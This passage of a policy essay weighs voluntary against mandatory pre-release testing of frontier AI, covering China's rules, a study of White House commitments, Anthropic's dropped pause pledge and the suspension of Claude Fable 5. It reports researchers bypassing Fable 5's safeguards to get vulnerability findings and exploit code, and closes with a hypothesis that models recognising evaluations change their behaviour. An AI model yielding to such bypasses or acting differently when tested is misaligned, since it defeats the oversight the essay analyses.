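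China's rules illustrate the risk of requiring the wrong tests. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe assessments that cover matters such as discrimination and "core socialist values". They find that Chinese regulation still mainly targets harmful content and information security rather than catastrophes. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made a voluntary pledge to do broader safety testing. Even so, Zhang and colleagues regard the compulsory assessments as a foundation and want regulators to extend them to catastrophic risks. Fixing an early rule that requires the wrong tests may be easier than starting with no rule.

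Cooperation also gives government testers much of the access that a statute would require. In the weeks before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the American government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A law could guarantee a minimum level of access for every model, but the most open developers might then stop volunteering more.

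Finally, a legislature can replace a voluntary regime with a mandate later, but it may find a mandate hard to repeal. Repealing a federal statute takes a vote in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Once the law is in place, auditors will earn their living from it, and large developers may come to support it because it hinders smaller competitors. Congress could reduce this problem by having the mandate expire after, say, four years unless renewed, but evaluators would then have less reason to hire permanent staff. Delaying a mandate can also do permanent harm if a dangerous model reaches the public in the meantime.

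### The case for replacing it

Representative Josh Gottheimer, co-sponsor of the American AI Security Act, sees the choice between mandatory and voluntary safeguards as a central disagreement in AI policy. In November he said it was very important to be "actually looking at these models before they're deployed", MeriTalk reported. Others took the same view years earlier in comments to NTIA. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, called voluntary evaluations insufficient, and three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, distrusted any system that "hinges on voluntary compliance".

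The most basic objection to a voluntary regime is that developers can leave. The Next Web described CAISI's agreements in May as commitments that companies can withdraw from at any time. A company that discovered a dangerous capability in its model could lawfully decline to submit it and release it anyway. CAISI has no power to demand documents or testimony, so it might not find out why. A developer can also stay in the agreement and rewrite its other promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

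A voluntary regime also doesn't cover companies that never join. Meta wasn't part of CAISI's May agreements, and a new developer could build a frontier model without signing anything. The administration's framework reportedly covers only closed models, even though a developer can't recall an open model after publishing its weights.

Companies that take part in a voluntary regime can lose sales to competitors that don't. To use invented figures, suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day, and each can either release immediately or spend a month on outside tests. Testing improves a company's reputation by an amount worth $20 million, but a company that tests while the other releases loses $50 million in sales to its competitor.

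| | Competitor tests | Competitor releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Gains $20 million | Loses $30 million |
| Company releases at once | Gains $50 million | Gains nothing |

Whatever the competitor does, the company makes more by releasing at once. If both do so, neither gains anything, although each would have gained $20 million if both had tested. A law that made both wait would leave both better off, so a company can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February and in June asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

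The example overstates the problem if testers can work while the company prepares its launch, since testing then adds little delay. It also assumes that the law applies to every serious competitor, and American law would not bind developers in China. But China already requires an assessment before release, so American companies would not be the only ones waiting for approval under an American mandate, even if the two countries tested for different things.

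### How companies kept their pledges

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI. For example, they promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, and to protect unreleased model weights. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The Biden administration set up no way to monitor compliance.

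In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point on an indicator if its own public documents contained enough evidence for it. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

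The average score was 53.3 per cent, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent and Apple lowest with 13.3 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

The scores for individual commitments varied even more. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent and its results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for each company. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor. The highest average, 92.2 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and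 images, but half the companies made no models that generate either, so they met the indicators automatically.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish what they were doing, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta scored one for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also couldn't establish whether the pledges had changed anything, since companies may have done the same work without them.

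The results are therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the pledges than that companies ignored them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to each kind of company, with a public report after about six months. Governments could ask for this without mandating testing, but the companies that published least would also have the least reason to agree.

In February 2026, Anthropic openly removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate protections, and it broke no law by doing so. A reasonable defence is that a careful company that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead.

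But a promise to pause is most useful when keeping it would be expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to drop it. Disclosure rules would not have prevented this. Even if the pledge had been in the framework that SB 53 requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days. A legislature that wants companies to pause in particular circumstances has to write that requirement into the law.

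### Why the government suspended Claude Fable 5

Governments can still intervene in model releases under a voluntary regime. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, for nearly three weeks. The company had released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defending computer systems.

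On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement, on the day of the order, mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

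How serious this was remains in dispute, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both sides' accounts. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including a competitor's, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the finding minor. But the government did not publish its order or its reasons, as Just Security noted at the time, so outsiders could not test the government's claim.

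The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

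After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but had restricted every foreign national. It is also unclear whether answering a question from abroad counts as exporting the model, because the user never receives its weights or code and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but shares that doubt.

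To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the directive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Four weeks earlier, the president's order had disclaimed any such approval process. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the directive imposed the mandatory preclearance that the order had ruled out, with even less process.

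The American government improvised a way to compel Anthropic when it had no law written for the purpose. Hostility to the company may partly explain this, since the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk and the defence secretary celebrated the export controls. But hostility can't be the whole explanation, because the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

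Given these two cases, the alternative to a mandate in the United States is voluntary testing with an unpredictable chance of an emergency order. A developer that opposes a mandate because it wants to plan its releases should take that chance into account. Both cases occurred under one administration, so they can't establish how governments in general behave.

Mandatory testing alone would not have prevented the dispute, because the government had already tested Fable 5. Officials lacked a rule for deciding which findings justified withdrawing a model, and Anthropic had no set procedure for challenging them. Anthropic wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set standards.

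Part of such a standard already exists in draft. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. But companies that sell models have an interest in a lenient scale, so a government body should set the score at which officials may act.

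### Does voluntary testing need a threat behind it?

Economists who study pollution have asked why companies agree to rules they could refuse. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator and a company that bargain over how much pollution the company will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a law. The company therefore compares the certain cost of an agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes.

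Suppose a testing law would cost a developer $10 million a year. If the developer thinks the law has a 60 per cent chance of passing if there is no voluntary agreement, it will accept voluntary testing that costs up to $6 million a year. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, it will accept no more than $1 million a year. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out other reasons to cooperate, such as useful advice from the testers.

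A voluntary agreement can work as well as a law if the threat of legislation is strong enough. Companies can often do voluntary work more cheaply because they choose how to do it. A developer facing a 60 per cent chance of a law requiring $10 million of testing would accept at most $6 million of voluntary testing. If $6 million of flexible testing found as much as $10 million of testing under the law, the agreement could produce the same result. But a developer in a strong bargaining position could negotiate a smaller commitment. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could turn out better or worse for the environment than legislation.

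When the threat of legislation fades, a voluntary agreement may survive but become weaker. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that a regulator and a single company can always find terms that suit both, but that there is generally less pollution control when legislation is less likely. For frontier AI, a developer could keep its agreement with CAISI but give testers fewer days, fewer engineers or a less useful version of the model. Counting the participating companies would not reveal this decline.

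When several companies are involved, each may hope that the others will do enough to satisfy the legislature. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can prevent an agreement. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies still have reason to take part while others stay out. CAISI's position in May looked similar, with five large developers taking part and Meta staying out, though Meta may have had reasons other than free-riding.

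Lyon and Maxwell (2004) found in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* that greater uncertainty about whether legislation will be proposed, or will pass, can make companies regulate themselves either more or less. The confusion in Congress is therefore not enough to predict whether developers will become more cooperative.

The Next Web argued in May that CAISI's influence depends on a believable threat of legislation, and that the administration's preference for light regulation weakens that threat. The Democrats' midterm victory has probably strengthened it since then, though a veto could still stop a law.

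The suspension of Fable 5 was a different kind of threat. Afterwards, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. These offers fit the theory, although the company also badly wanted its products back.

The threat of compulsion encourages developers to cooperate only if cooperating makes compulsion less likely. Suppose compulsion would cost a developer $10 million, and cooperating cuts the chance of compulsion from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. Cooperation is then worth $5 million to the developer. If cooperating cuts the chance only to 50 per cent, it is worth $1 million. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and still had to withdraw two models on the day it received the order. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperation offers little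 protection.

Britain doesn't fit neatly with the theory that developers cooperate because they face a threat of legislation. The promised legislation has not appeared, yet UK AISI took part in testing Fable 5 before its release. Developers may value the institute's advice, since it has far more money and staff than CAISI. They also face laws in the European Union and California, so the British case can't show what would happen if there were no threat at all. But it suggests that a government can partly replace the threat by running a testing institute that companies want to work with.

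### How long should a legislature wait?

Someone who accepts that a mandate would be better in the long run may still want to wait, because preparation reduces transition costs. Suppose, using invented units and numbers, that a mandate would do *g* more units of good each month than the voluntary regime, after subtracting the mandate's ongoing costs. Introducing it today would have a transition cost of 24 units, and every six months of preparation would halve that cost.

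If the legislature waits *t* months, the public loses *gt* units of benefit and then bears a transition cost of 24 × 2^(−*t*/6). Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the transition cost is falling by more than *g* units a month. It initially falls by 24 × ln 2 / 6, or about 2.8 units a month, then more slowly as the remaining cost shrinks.

With *g* = 1, the best time to start the mandate is after about 8.8 months, when the transition cost is falling by 1 unit a month. The public loses 8.8 units by waiting, and the transition cost is then 8.7, for a total of 17.5 instead of the 24 from starting immediately. With *g* = 3, it is best to start immediately, because even the first month of preparation saves less than a month of the mandate is worth.

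| Extra benefit of the mandate per month (*g*) | Best wait if preparation halves the cost every 6 months | Best wait if it halves the cost every 12 months | Best wait if nobody prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 months | 17.7 months | None |
| 1 | 8.8 months | 5.7 months | None |
| 2 | 2.8 months | None | None |
| 3 | None | None | None |

The last column matters most for the United States. The cost falls only if somebody writes the tests, hires the evaluators and builds the secure sites. If the legislature waits 8.8 months and nobody does this work, the public loses 8.8 units and the cost is still the full 24. Slow preparation can also be a reason to start sooner, as the second row shows, because each month of waiting then saves less. CAISI's lack of readiness is therefore a reason to wait only if CAISI is preparing. Its flat appropriation and lack of a permanent leader suggest that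 it is not preparing quickly.

Congress can decide separately when to pass a law and when its requirements take effect, though. It could pass a mandate now and have it take effect in nine months, which would give companies and evaluators a reason to prepare. They may do very little to prepare if Congress instead delays the vote by nine months.

People disagree far more about *g* than about the arithmetic. Someone who thinks CAISI already sees nearly every dangerous model will put *g* close to zero, while someone who expects a catastrophic model within a year will put it well above 3. The value of *g* would be negative if the mandate's tests were so poor, or developers became so secretive, that officials learned less than they do now. In that case the legislature should keep the voluntary regime. Nobody has measured *g*, and more preparation at CAISI won't settle the disagreement.

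*g* also rises as models become more capable, since an untested model can do more harm. If *g* started at 1 and doubled every six months, the best wait would fall from 8.8 months to 4.4. *g* would rise even faster if developers began to withhold models, and more slowly if the voluntary regime improved. A legislature that decides to wait should therefore reconsider whenever the models or the companies' behaviour changes.

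### Conditions for keeping, supplementing or replacing the regime

A legislature could base its decision on what officials can observe. In the table, supplementing the regime means keeping the tests voluntary while adding legal duties around them, such as disclosure. The thresholds are suggestions.

| What to watch | Keep it if | Supplement it if | Replace it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Every developer submits its frontier models, and outsiders can confirm this | Developers say they take part, but nobody outside can confirm it | A developer releases a frontier model after refusing a test |
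| Access | Testers get the time and model versions they ask for | Access differs greatly between companies | A company reduces access for two releases in a row |
| Serious findings | Developers fix them before release | Developers fix them but don't report how | A developer releases a model without fixing one |
| Promises | Companies keep or strengthen them | Companies change them without notice | Companies weaken them as their models become more dangerous |
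| Preparation | Tests and staffing improve on a published schedule | Work has money but is running late | The evaluator is ready, or preparation has stopped |
| Emergency orders | Officials issue none | Officials issue one and publish their reasons | Officials repeatedly use powers meant for something else |

Two of the conditions in the last column had arguably been met by December 2026. Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause, and the administration had intervened in two companies' releases without a law designed for it. Neither event proves that compulsory testing would work better. They support writing rules for stopping a model, and for any commitment the public needs to rely on, more than they support making every test compulsory at once.

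Outsiders can't judge participation, access or the handling of findings, because CAISI's agreements are confidential and it has stopped publishing its assessments of American models. CAISI could fix much of this without revealing anything about a particular model by publishing annual totals: how many frontier models American developers released, how many of them it tested before release, how many days of access it requested and received, and how many serious problems remained at release. If the administration won't allow that, Congress could require it. Publishing these totals needs no new test methods and would give legislators better evidence for deciding whether to keep the voluntary regime.

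Congress could also write the threat into law in advance. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied this approach for diffuse pollution such as farm runoff, in which a regulator sets a target, invites voluntary action and imposes a penalty if the target is missed. For frontier AI, a statute could leave testing voluntary but require any developer that released an untested frontier model to submit its models for the following three years. The threat would then remain even if Congress lost interest. The duty would fall only on developers that refused testing, so those that cooperated would know they were safe from it whatever other companies did. The statute would need an exception for models that CAISI had been too busy to test.

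The case for keeping tests voluntary can vary by risk and is strongest for loss of control. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, hypothesises that disclosure stops working as a remedy when a model can recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour. The hypothesis is based on one analyst's reading of six cases. If it is right, such a model would fool a compulsory test as easily as a voluntary one. For that risk, the voluntary agreements are worth keeping mainly for the joint research they allow, until CAISI and the developers have a test that a law could sensibly require.
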